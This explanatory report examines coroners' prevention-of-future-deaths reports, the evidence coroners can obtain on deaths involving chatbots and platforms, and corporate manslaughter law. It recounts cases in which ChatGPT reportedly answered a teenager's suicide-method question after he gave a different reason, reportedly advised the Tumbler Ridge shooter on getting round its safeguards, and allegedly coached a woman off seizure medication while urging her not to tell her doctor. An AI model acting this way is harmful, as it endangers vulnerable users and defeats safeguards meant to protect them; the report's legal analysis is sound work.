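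Pinterest offered the most. Its *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) lists five actions that the company planned to complete by the end of 2023. It would develop and test ways to show teenagers less depressive content, remove self-harm references in artwork, memes and jokes, have an outside company test its moderation, consult mental health experts, and keep working on age checks. It rejected separate platforms because it thought running two moderation systems would weaken both.

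The coroner gave Twitter extra time to respond, and its reply, *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023), is dated 9 February. Twitter had not seen the inquest's evidence because it had not been an interested person. It listed existing safeguards and argued that teenagers on a separate platform might lose the support of adults who noticed they were struggling.

Donelan (2022), then the Secretary of State, answered almost every concern by pointing to the Online Safety Bill. The Bill would require platforms to protect children from harmful content and put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge of enforcement. She also described recent additions to the Bill, including a new offence of encouraging self-harm and a duty on platforms to explain how they enforced their own age limits.

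### Did the report change anything?

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but it cannot simply be credited to the coroner's concerns, because the government had introduced the Bill on 17 March 2022, seven months before Walker wrote. Ministers were already citing the Bill in replies to other coroners. Dorries (2022), Donelan's predecessor, cited it that March in response to a report on the deaths of four men, and the health department (DHSC, 2022) cited it when another coroner raised harmful pro-suicide content online.

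Molly's case more plausibly helped to strengthen the Bill and keep it moving. On 20 October, a week after the report, Donelan told MPs that the inquest showed why protecting children had to be the Bill's first priority, and promised to strengthen that part of it (House of Commons, *Child Protection Online*, 2022). She cited the inquest rather than the report. In the Lords on 7 November, Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, used the report to ask when the Bill would return (Hansard, 2022). Ten days later the Children's Coalition (2022), a group of nearly forty organisations, complained to Donelan that the Bill's next stage in the Commons had already slipped three times. So many people were pressing for the same thing that it is hard to say what the report added.

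It is similarly hard to tell whether the report caused the companies' changes. Meta and Snap had launched their parental tools earlier in 2022, before the coroner wrote the report. The report may have had no influence on them, or the approaching inquest may already have had some. The case for the report's influence is strongest for Pinterest, which presented its five actions as a response to it. But these were promises, and when the deadline came at the end of 2023, the coroner had no power to ask whether Pinterest had kept them.

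None of the four companies agreed to separate adults from children, the first concern on Walker's list. In January 2023, before Twitter had replied, Malay Mail reported that Molly's father, Ian Russell, had called the companies' reaction "underwhelming and unsurprising" and said that regulation was the only way to end their inertia. *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*, from the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity set up in Molly's name, was equally critical.

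### Counting the replies

Every recipient of the Molly Russell report replied, but a reply does not show that the recipient changed anything. Most of the evidence on PFD reports concerns replies because researchers can count them more easily than changes.

Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, after about 2% of the inquests they concluded. That was 8% fewer than the 713 in 2024, which the Ministry of Justice had recorded as a 25% increase on 2023. *Chief Coroner's annual report 2024* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, gives the 2023 total as 569. The rise and fall may reflect coroners' willingness to write reports as much as the number of dangers they found.

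Estimates of how many replies are missing differ by a factor of more than ten. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project that collects the published reports, found that 25.2% of responses were overdue on 1 July 2025, according to TLT. An article shared by Patient Safety Learning says the tracker found no reply to 1,495 reports, or 28% of the total, and replies from only some of the recipients to another 741. Yet in her annual report for 2024, the Chief Coroner counted 16 reports from that year with a reply outstanding, about 2%.

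The tracker covers only what the Chief Coroner's office publishes, and a reply can exist without appearing on the office's website. The office cannot publish a reply until the coroner has received and forwarded it. The recipient may have an extension, and can also object to publication. Under the 2026 policy, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* summarises, the office may withhold a reply that would make no sense after redaction or that tries to challenge the coroner's decision. The absence of a reply from the website is therefore weak evidence that an organisation ignored a coroner.

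The official count, by contrast, can understate the number of missing replies. The Chief Coroner's office lists an organisation only after the coroner's staff confirm that no reply has arrived, and a busy coroner's office may never do so. The official count also covers only one year, while the tracker's total goes back to 2013. The true rate of non-response probably lies somewhere between the two.

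In *Deaths in the NHS* (2024), Georgia Richards, the epidemiologist who founded the tracker, found published replies to only 35% of the coroners' reports sent to the London Ambulance Service, against 67% for the services in Yorkshire and on the south-east coast. Some of that gap may be due to ambulance services not replying, and some to coroners not forwarding the replies they received.

Publishing the names of organisations that fail to reply may have helped. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 25 reports that lack a reply due in 2024. The numbers for the next three half-years are 12, 9 and 3. The Ministry of Justice and the prison service, or a prison, account for ten of the original 25 and none of the later ones, which suggests that at least one part of government became better at replying. But 12 in six months is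 about the same rate as 25 in a year, so the improvement did not begin immediately. All three missing replies on the latest list, published in June 2026, were due by mid-February, so coroners' offices may not have reported later ones yet.

Publicity also works better on some organisations than others. Quora, the American question-and-answer website, is on the 2024 list, and its reply to a London coroner was due that June. A foreign technology company may have much less to lose by ignoring a coroner than a hospital trust, which has to think about its regulator and its local newspaper. Clyde & Co warn of a two-tier system in which conscientious organisations answer and others ignore the duty without consequence.

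### From replies to changes, and from changes to lives

In a study of maternal deaths, about three in ten of the organisations that coroners wrote to had a published reply reporting a promised or completed change. Researchers searched the 4,435 coroners' reports published between July 2013 and August 2023 and found 29 that involved the death of a woman during pregnancy or within a year of its end. Coroners had sent these to 53 organisations, of which 20 (38%) had a published reply. In 16 of the 20, the organisation reported a change, such as a new local policy, more training or more staff. The true share that made or promised changes may be higher, because some replies are never published.

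Some of the changes were specific. After a woman died when a drug used to induce labour ruptured her womb, the hospital brought its dose into line with national guidance and required a medical review before giving the drug to women who had given birth before. But the researchers relied on organisations' own accounts, as a coroner must. A review by the Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody, which TLT's lawyers cite, was less encouraging. It sampled replies about deaths in custody and found that very few set out a timetable for the changes, although regulation 29 requires one, and that almost none dealt with wider problems in the system.

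A reply doesn't show whether a change saved lives, and counting later deaths may not help much either. Suppose a fault kills an average of two people a year nationally, and a PFD report leads to a change that halves the rate. Deaths this rare vary so much by chance that, even without the change, any given year would have about a one in seven chance of no deaths (e⁻² ≈ 0.135, if the deaths are independent). A researcher who knew the old rate exactly would still need about ten years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the conventional 5% significance threshold. By then the hospitals would have changed much else. The problem is worse in a single hospital, which would probably have gone years without another such death anyway.

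Australia and New Zealand have gone further in collecting the evidence. Their National Coronial Information System holds data on every death reported to a coroner in either country, and its staff research national trends for coroners who are drafting recommendations. TLT's lawyers credit the data with contributing to mandatory helmets for quad bike riders and subsidies for roll-over protection on the bikes, and report similar work on house fires and on infants strangled by window-blind cords. These examples do not show how many deaths the coroners prevented, since manufacturers, regulators and campaigners may have been working on the same dangers.

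The effect of a warning is easier to measure in software, because an investigator can count errors without waiting for deaths. In the hospital case, the vendor could run the agent on tens of thousands of old alerts, before and after a change, and compare how many it wrongly closed. A coroner is not allowed to prescribe that test, but could raise the concern that nobody had measured the error and leave the vendor to conclude that it should run one.

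### Should somebody keep track?

At present, a coroner in Leeds may connect a fault to a warning made in Cardiff two years earlier only by happening to search the website. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's fifth annual review of reports to health and social care providers, *Prevention of future deaths reports in inquests* (2026), covers more than 300 of them. The firm notes that the coroners' concerns are rarely unique to the organisation that received them. This could mean that warnings do not spread, though the same themes would also recur if every recipient fixed its own problem and the next death happened somewhere else.

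The judiciary has improved the website's search and, since January 2023, has published the full text of reports there. It has also stopped sorting new reports into categories, so anyone looking for deaths that involved AI would have to guess which words the coroner had used. A coroner who did not know that a product contained a language model would not have mentioned one.

TLT's lawyers propose an independent statutory body to follow up PFD reports. It could compel organisations to reply, check whether their actions dealt with the danger, and publish the results. The government could also fund a national research service, perhaps by supporting the tracker, which receives no public money. A more radical version would replace many local reports with national recommendations drawn from all the data.

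Clyde & Co are unconvinced that the system needs substantial reform. They argue that if only about 2% of reports go unanswered, the system is broadly effective and non-compliance is marginal. They also doubt that an overstretched coroner service could take on enforcement. Neither argument fully answers the proposal. A high reply rate is weak evidence that anyone acted, and a separate body would handle enforcement so that coroners could keep to their judicial role.

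A better objection to letting such a body enforce changes is that PFD reports lack the safeguards enforcement would require. A coroner can issue one without hearing from the recipient, even where another coroner might reasonably disagree, and cannot withdraw it after a mistake. That is tolerable when the recipient only has to write a letter in response. If a report could lead to an order or a fine, recipients would be entitled to contest it, and inquests would grow longer as their lawyers tried to prevent a report. The new body would also need enough expertise to judge remedies in fields from midwifery to recommendation algorithms, where regulators such as the Care Quality Commission and Ofcom already work.

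A body with a narrower job would avoid most of these problems. It could record what each organisation had promised and by when, ask for evidence once the date had passed, and publish the answer, without having to decide whether the coroner was right. In January 2024, for example, it could have asked Pinterest for the results of the external tests of its moderation. The Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex, has been examining whether this kind of follow-up is missing and who should provide it.

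## What have coroners been able to find out about deaths involving chatbots and online platforms?

A coroner can warn only about dangers that the evidence reveals. When someone dies after using a chatbot or a website, a company often holds much of that evidence, and the company is often American. Coroners have struggled to get the evidence, and so far they have learned most from the dead person's phone.

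### A conversation on a phone

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, took his own life on 4 May 2025. At his inquest in Winchester on 31 March 2026, Detective Sergeant Garry Knight described Luca's use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Luca asked it about methods of suicide at about 12.30 a.m., hours before he died. ChatGPT directed him to organisations such as Samaritans, but answered the question after he gave a different reason for asking.

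Police also found 14 farewell messages to family and friends on the phone, according to *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a summary of news reports by the aggregator Particle.news. His parents told the inquest they had not known he was struggling, and the court heard that the culture at his former school had been a "formative" factor in his difficulties. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, recorded the death as suicide.

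Wilkinson said ChatGPT seemed somewhat cautious about why Luca was asking, but that this did not stop the conversation. He said he was worried about the impact of AI software but felt unable to act because its scope was growing. The Guardian mentions no PFD report, and his remark about feeling unable to act suggests that he did not write one.

The law probably allowed Wilkinson to do more than that, since a coroner can report a danger without proposing a remedy. He had evidence that a 16-year-old had got past a specific safeguard in ChatGPT, and he could have reported that to OpenAI or Ofcom without taking a position on AI in general. He may have thought a report would add little, since OpenAI said it was already updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct users to support. But a PFD report would have obliged the company to say, normally in public, whether the update dealt with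 this weakness. Other coroners could also have consulted the report.

Luca's phone showed when he had used ChatGPT and what he and the chatbot had written. It could not show why the safeguard failed, whether OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the conversation, or whether its staff knew that users were getting past the safeguard in this way. A chatbot can also give different replies to the same question, so even a perfect transcript is weak evidence of how the product usually behaves. Only OpenAI could have supplied the missing information, and the press accounts mention no witness from the company.

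A transcript also doesn't establish whether the chatbot contributed to the death, because someone who had already decided to end his life might have found the same information elsewhere. The reports of the inquest mention no finding on this. Yet the OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the system's failure "directly contributed" to his death. Counting chatbot deaths from databases like this will therefore give firmer answers about their cause than the inquests did.

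Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* summarises the inquest into the death of Charlotte Leader, 23. Her last recorded activity was on 30 July 2024, when she sent messages to ChatGPT asking for help. She had been dead for about a year when someone found her, and the pathologist could not determine the cause. The messages helped to establish when she was last alive but not how she died, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion.

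### Asking through Ofcom

A coroner who cannot access the dead person's accounts has to ask the company for the data. A Schedule 5 notice works well enough against a hospital trust, but a coroner has no practical way to enforce one against a company with no presence in England and Wales. When the person who died was a child, section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 offers a way round this through Ofcom's powers.

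The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Obtaining Information Regarding the Use of Online Services* (2025), the Chief Coroner's guidance on the subject, sets out the steps. The coroner sends the Schedule 5 notice to Ofcom instead of the company. Ofcom can then require any online service it regulates to supply information about the child's use of it, and can take enforcement action against a service that fails to comply. The information can include:

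- what the child saw
- how they came to see it, including the part that algorithms played
- how they interacted with it, for instance by pausing on it or sharing it
- what they posted themselves

In principle, this goes well beyond what can be learned from a phone, because it covers how the product selected the material. But the Chief Coroner advises against asking for too much. She suggests it might be better to request a description of how a recommender system works than its code, so that nobody needs a specialist to interpret the answer. That is sensible for most inquests, but a company's description of its own system is the evidence a coroner is least able to check.

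Section 101 does not cover the deaths of adults, although Ofcom can prepare a report for a coroner about any death. It also covers only regulated services. As passed in 2023, the Act regulated search engines and services on which users encounter each other's content. A chatbot that offered neither search nor other users' content might fall outside the Act, though ChatGPT's web search probably brings at least part of that product within it.

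### Leo Barber

Leo Barber, a 16-year-old from south London, died by suicide on 28 November 2023, while under the care of crisis mental health services. In August 2023 he had used his Gmail address to open an account on an online forum about suicide. His inquest ended on 18 September 2025, and the coroner, Edmund Gritt, set out his findings in *Leo Barber* (2025), a PFD report to Google.

Gritt found that Leo was probably already suicidal when he came to the forum, and he saw no post that expressly urged Leo to end his life. But he concluded that other members' apparent approval had probably reinforced Leo's decision, and so had contributed to his death. The inquest also found that NHS mental health services had missed an opportunity to prevent the death, according to Garden Court North's *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber finds missed opportunity* (2025), an account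 from the chambers of the family's barrister.

The coroner could make the finding about the forum because Leo's parents gave police what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without those details, Gritt wrote, his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". Some of Leo's posts showed that he had read other material on the forum, but even with the login details the coroner had no evidence of what it was.

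Gritt tried the official route, sending Ofcom a Schedule 5 notice that asked it to use section 101 to obtain evidence from Google about Leo's online activity, but Google supplied no material. He understood Google's position to be that its American parent, Google LLC, held the data and was outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales, and that US law prohibited it from complying. He took no view on the conflict between the two countries' laws. His PFD report raised two concerns. The first was that a child in crisis could reach such material at all. The second, which was more unusual, was that a company that frustrates coroners' investigations creates a risk of more deaths, because those investigations help to prevent them.

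Google (2025) replied on 3 December, a day before the deadline. It described how Google Search handles queries about suicide and pointed out that the coroner had not suggested Leo found the forum through a search. Records of his searches might have shown whether he did. On section 101, Google relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when companies may hand over the contents of communications they store for users. It said it had told Ofcom that it could not comply with a formal notice "if one had been issued".

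That phrase suggests that Ofcom never issued one. If so, nobody tested section 101 in Leo's case, because the matter ended after Ofcom asked and Google explained why it would refuse. A formal notice would have forced Google either to break British law or to argue its point before a regulator that can impose penalties, and a court might eventually have decided whether the American statute was a good excuse. Google's argument also concerned stored content, so it doesn't settle whether the company could have supplied other records, such as the dates on which Leo used particular services.

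Google listed other ways to obtain a dead user's data. Police can request it for criminal investigations through the UK's legal assistance arrangements with the United States. Relatives or the administrators of an estate can apply for an American court order, using a template Google provides. Users can also nominate someone in advance to receive parts of their account data if they die, though few 16-year-olds are likely to do so. Google listed no route for coroners, who are neither criminal investigators nor relatives. Parents would have to obtain the evidence through an American court and then pass it to the coroner.

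US federal law lets American courts order people in their districts to give evidence for use in a foreign tribunal, and a coroner could seek such an order. But it is uncertain whether a court would treat an inquest as a tribunal for this purpose, and the order would probably not override the Stored Communications Act.

Google said it was discussing the issues with Ofcom and the government. Companies have had incentives to delay before. Meta disclosed examples of more than a thousand posts that Molly Russell had engaged with, but only in the month before the final hearing of her inquest, according to a letter from the Molly Rose Foundation (2025).

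### Keeping the data from disappearing

The data must also still exist when somebody asks for it, and some companies delete dormant accounts quickly. According to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), since 30 September 2025 the regulator has had to issue a data preservation notice when a coroner gives it certain details about a child who has died. The company must then keep any data it holds about the child for a year, and the coroner can ask for extensions of up to six months at a time. Intentionally deleting or altering the data is a criminal offence for which senior managers may be liable, according to Outer Temple Chambers' *Enhanced Information Gathering Powers for Coroners in Child Death Investigations*.

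The duty begins only when a coroner writes to Ofcom. The coroner has to say which services matter, and would not list a chatbot without knowing that the child had talked to one. In January 2026 Baroness Kidron told the House of Lords that coroners were not routinely asking for preservation notices and that Ofcom was not routinely using its section 101 powers either (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

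She was speaking in support of Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools Sweeney died in April 2022. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) describes the case. Jools's final inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. TikTok had declined to give a police officer his data without a court order, which the officer could not get because she was not investigating an indictable offence, meaning one serious enough for a Crown Court. The criminal route that Google recommends is therefore closed in many coroners' cases, where nobody suspects a serious crime. In July 2026 the High Court ordered a fresh inquest, partly for reasons concerning Jools's social media use. TikTok confirmed that it still had some of his data.

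Roome's campaign produced "Jools' Law", section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). When a senior coroner learns of the death of a child aged 5 to 17, they will have to notify Ofcom within five working days, unless the death needs no investigation or the child's internet use is irrelevant to it. Ofcom will then issue preservation notices. Preserving the data will become the default, so a coroner will need a reason not to do it. But the main duty is not yet in force. The official text of the section lists only one technical provision as having started, on 29 June 2026.

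The new law will also shorten the first preservation period in England and Wales from a year to six months. Leo Barber's inquest ended almost 22 months after his death, so a coroner in a similar case would have to ask for three extensions. The law requires companies to preserve data but does not make foreign companies hand it over. If Jools' Law had been in force in 2023, Google might have kept Leo's records and still refused to produce them.

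### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

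Within weeks, journalists rather than investigators revealed what OpenAI had known beforehand. The Wall Street Journal reported it first, and the company later confirmed it. According to Mother Jones (2026), in June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. A group of staff debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The company banned the account, but Van Rootselaar later opened another.

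OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, and said at the end of February that it had since changed its policy and would have sent her messages to law enforcement under the new one, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police beforehand. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026).

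The chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest on 3 March. In the BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026), he said that a jury would examine the circumstances of all nine deaths and make recommendations. The scope includes how mental health and public safety services work together, how the killer obtained guns, support for people in northern and rural communities, and how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police. The June 2025 decision raises the last of these issues.

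But Baidwan said he has no power to compel OpenAI to take part, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He expected most businesses to co-operate because it is in their interests. That may not be true of OpenAI, which faces dozens of lawsuits over the same events, because anything its staff told a coroner's jury could help the people suing it. On the other hand, staying away from the inquest into one of Canada's worst mass shootings would be embarrassing.

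Baidwan did not set a date in March, but he said the inquest would not join his office's backlog and might not need to wait for the police. Without OpenAI's participation, the jury could still hear what police found on the devices and what mental health services and firearms officers knew. But it could not ask the people who decided against calling the police what they had read, what the alternatives were, or how often they had faced similar decisions. Its recommendations on AI companies would rest mainly on press reports and whatever had come out in court.

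### What lawsuits can bring out

Victims' families filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in April, and survivors filed thirty more around the start of September, according to a news report on the website of Edelson, a law firm that has brought several cases against the company. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (*Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026).

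British Columbia's government filed its own suit in September. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced it on the 21st and said that OpenAI had refused the province's request for the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that management overruled them. It argues that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested those allegations. OpenAI said in a short statement that it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement, but did not explain the refusal.

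The suit may already have achieved more than the request did. By early December the complete chat logs were an exhibit to the province's complaint, and OpenAI was asking the court to keep them secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal on 3 December. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog about AI, gives the fullest account. OpenAI and its co-defendants had cited the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act in support of secrecy. The judge noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, or that the company cannot consent to disclosure.

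The last finding could matter to coroners because Google relied on the same statute in Leo Barber's case. A coroner who receives this argument from a chatbot company can now cite an American judge who was not persuaded by it. The finding does not show that Google was wrong, however. An email is a message between two users that a company stores, whereas a chatbot conversation is between a user and the company's own product, so the company may count as a party to it. The judge also decided only that OpenAI had failed to make its case on this occasion.

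According to Bot Mutiny, the judge told the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December with narrow redactions, mainly of guidance on weapons and the names of living people. The two sides had another two weeks to argue about the complete logs. Some coverage overstated the order. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), for instance, reported that she had ordered the communications made public.

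OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the suits. In September it argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December it added that it has no duty to warn the police, unlike a psychotherapist, who may have one when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT also advised her on getting round its safeguards (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). Both could be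 true of a long series of conversations.

Americans depend on lawsuits for this kind of evidence partly because most states have nothing like an English inquest. In many states a medical examiner, usually a doctor, certifies the cause of death and classifies its manner as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Medical examiners normally hold no public hearing, and nobody has to write to a company about preventing future deaths. A medical examiner can certify that someone died of a seizure without establishing why they had stopped taking their medication.

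Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle, died in February 2026, probably of uncontrolled seizures. In a suit filed in October, her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her to come off her seizure medication rapidly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor, as Cara reported in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (2026).

If a case like this survives the early motions, the family's lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal documents and question its staff under oath. That lets them ask what the company knew, which the Winchester inquest apparently could not do. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died less than a month before Luca Cella Walker. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* recalls an allegation, made in a suit over Raine's death, that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged Raine's messages. Nobody has reported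 whether the monitoring flagged Luca's messages.

Lawsuits also have weaknesses as a way of finding out how someone died. Lawyers write a complaint to win, and the public often reads it months or years before a court tests its claims. A judge may keep a company's internal documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before trial. Families also need a lawyer willing to take the case, whereas an English coroner has to investigate a suspected unnatural death whether or not anyone can be sued.

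The Tumbler Ridge cases could also end early. If the judge accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, the negligence claims may fail before any of its managers testify. If she instead sends the cases to British Columbia, OpenAI would probably have to disclose relevant documents there as a defendant, even though the province's chief coroner could not make it produce them for his inquest.

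## When can an organisation be convicted of killing someone?

Only a criminal court can convict an organisation of causing a death. A coroner cannot name a culprit, and a civil judge can only order a defendant to pay. Before 2008, courts in England and Wales hardly ever convicted organisations of causing a death, because prosecutors had to prove that one person at the top was guilty. In a large organisation, the people whose mistakes are easiest to prove usually work much lower down.

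### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who should have made sure they were closed, had left the car deck. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge, and managers ashore had dismissed the idea. The judge who led the official inquiry found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

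An inquest jury returned verdicts of unlawful killing that October, and prosecutors later charged the operating company, P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven individuals with manslaughter. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, a review of the Act's first decade of cases, notes that the P&O case established that a company could face the charge. But in October 1990 the trial judge directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals, and the prosecution dropped the case against the other two. Under the identification doctrine, a company was guilty only if someone who was its "directing mind" was personally guilty, and the evidence did not show that anyone who ran P&O's ferries was guilty.

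Prosecutors could not get round this by adding the faults together, because judges refused to combine several people's failings into one act of gross negligence by the company. They refused in a case that arose from the Herald inquest, and again in 2000 in a case about a rail crash at Southall in west London that had killed seven people. A company could therefore escape conviction because its carelessness was spread among many people.

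### Why the old rule favoured large companies

The House of Lords had set out the doctrine in 1971, in a case about a Tesco store that advertised a special offer on washing powder when it had only full-price packs left. As Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) explains, the judges did not attribute the store manager's mistake to Tesco, because a store manager did not represent the company's directing mind and will.

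In a small firm, the directing mind is often the person who makes the fatal mistake. Four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and a jury convicted Peter Kite and OLL Limited, the activity company he owned. Kite went to prison and the company paid a £60,000 fine. Chan (2011), in *History of corporate manslaughter*, calls this the only successful prosecution of a company for gross negligence manslaughter. Roper, relying on a later doctoral study, counts eight convictions, all of small companies, out of 30 companies charged under the old law.

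Directors of a large company seldom touch the equipment or supervise the shift, so they are unlikely to be personally guilty of manslaughter. The law also gave them a reason not to get involved. In 2018 the High Court considered fraud charges against Barclays over payments to Qatari investors. It held that even the bank's chief executive and finance director were not its directing mind for the deal, because the board had not given them full authority to make it. The prosecution's own case was that the board did not know the true nature of the payments. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, later pointed out that a company with a complex structure and an uninvolved board was less likely to be liable than one whose directors paid attention.

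### What prosecutors have to prove now

According to the *Explanatory Notes Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2007), the Law Commission proposed an offence of corporate killing in 1996, and the government consulted on it in 2000 and published a draft Bill in 2005. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* came into force in April 2008. Under the Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes someone's death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed them. The way its senior management ran those activities must also be a substantial element in the breach.

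The law of negligence must recognise the duty, and the Act must list it. The list covers duties to workers and people in custody, duties as an occupier of premises, and duties connected with supplying goods or services or with any other commercial activity. A supplier can owe the duty even if the customer paid nothing, and the company cannot escape it by arguing that the victim accepted the risk. The judge decides whether the duty existed.

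Public bodies have several exemptions. Prosecutors cannot base a case on a policy decision, such as how to allocate public money. An NHS body's response to an emergency is also largely exempt, including the order in which it treats patients, but the treatment itself is not.

A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" of the organisation. According to the CPS, judges often explain this to juries in words from individual manslaughter cases, such as "truly, exceptionally bad". The jury must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, how seriously, and how great a risk of death that posed. It may also consider whether "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. Evidence of cost cutting or an earlier near miss can also be relevant. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone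 foresaw the death.

These factors would have made a great difference in the Herald case. The company's ferries had sailed with their doors open before, and a jury could have treated that history, and the managers' response to the captains' requests, as evidence against the company itself.

"Senior management" means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually running them. They need not be directors. The CPS gives the example of a regional manager whose region is a substantial part of the business. Prosecutors can add together the failings of several senior managers, and no single failing has to be gross, because the jury judges the organisation as a whole. A single lapse by a senior manager may not be enough, because the Act concerns how senior managers ran the organisation's activities.

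The size of the organisation still matters. Roper quotes an example that MPs raised when they examined the draft Bill: a company with one factory would be liable if a failure by very senior management caused a death there, but a company with ten factories might not be. The answer depends partly on what makes an activity "substantial". Clyde & Co's *One way or another* (2026) points out that the CPS's regional example seems to depend on size, while the official notes to newer legislation with a similar definition refer to the activity's importance. Importance looks like the better measure, because a ferry company's safety department may employ few people, but every sailing depends on its work.

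Prosecutors must also prove that the breach made a more than minimal contribution to the death. Coroners apply much the same test, but they need only find the contribution more likely than not, while a criminal jury must be sure. If the breach was a failure to act, prosecutors must show that the person would otherwise have survived, or at least would not have died when and how they did.

This makes it very hard to convict an organisation for raising the odds of a death. If poor staffing more than doubled a hospital's rate of fatal infections, a coroner could find that it probably contributed to any particular death, but no jury could be sure of that from the figures alone. The share of these deaths due to the staffing is (r₁ − r₀)/r₁, where r₀ is the old rate and r₁ the new one, so if being sure meant 95% confidence (the law gives no number), the rate would have to rise twentyfold. Civil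 courts have relaxed the rules on causation for some industrial diseases, but the CPS says those exceptions do not apply to corporate manslaughter.

The allegation is usually fairly concrete. In Lion Steel, one of the earliest cases under the Act, the charge was that senior management had caused an employee's death by failing to ensure a safe system for working at roof height (Gilbart, in *HHJ Gilbart QC sentence remarks R v Lion Steel*).

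### Penalties

The main penalty is a fine, and the guideline range depends on the organisation's annual turnover. Roper sets out the ranges that have applied since February 2016.

| Annual turnover | Guideline fine |
|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £180,000 to £800,000 |
| £2 million to £10 million | £350,000 to £2.8 million |
| £10 million to £50 million | £1.2 million to £7.5 million |
| Over £50 million | £3 million to £20 million |

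A court can go beyond these ranges for a very large organisation, and can decide that putting the offender out of business is acceptable. The average fine under the Act was just over £300,000 by April 2021, nearly ten times the average under the old law. But 16 of the 29 companies convicted by then had gone into liquidation or disappeared from the company register, some before sentencing, so it is doubtful that they all paid in full.

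The court can also make a publicity order, which forces the organisation to advertise its conviction, for instance in a local newspaper or on its own website. A remedial order requires the organisation to correct the breach, or any wider deficiency in its safety policies that the breach revealed, and ignoring the order is a further offence. In principle this goes further than a coroner's powers, because a coroner may not even recommend a remedy, but Roper found no case in which a court had made a remedial order. She thinks inspectors should have ordered the necessary changes long before the trial. That is probably right for a collapsing trench, but less obviously so for a danger that no inspector is responsible for.

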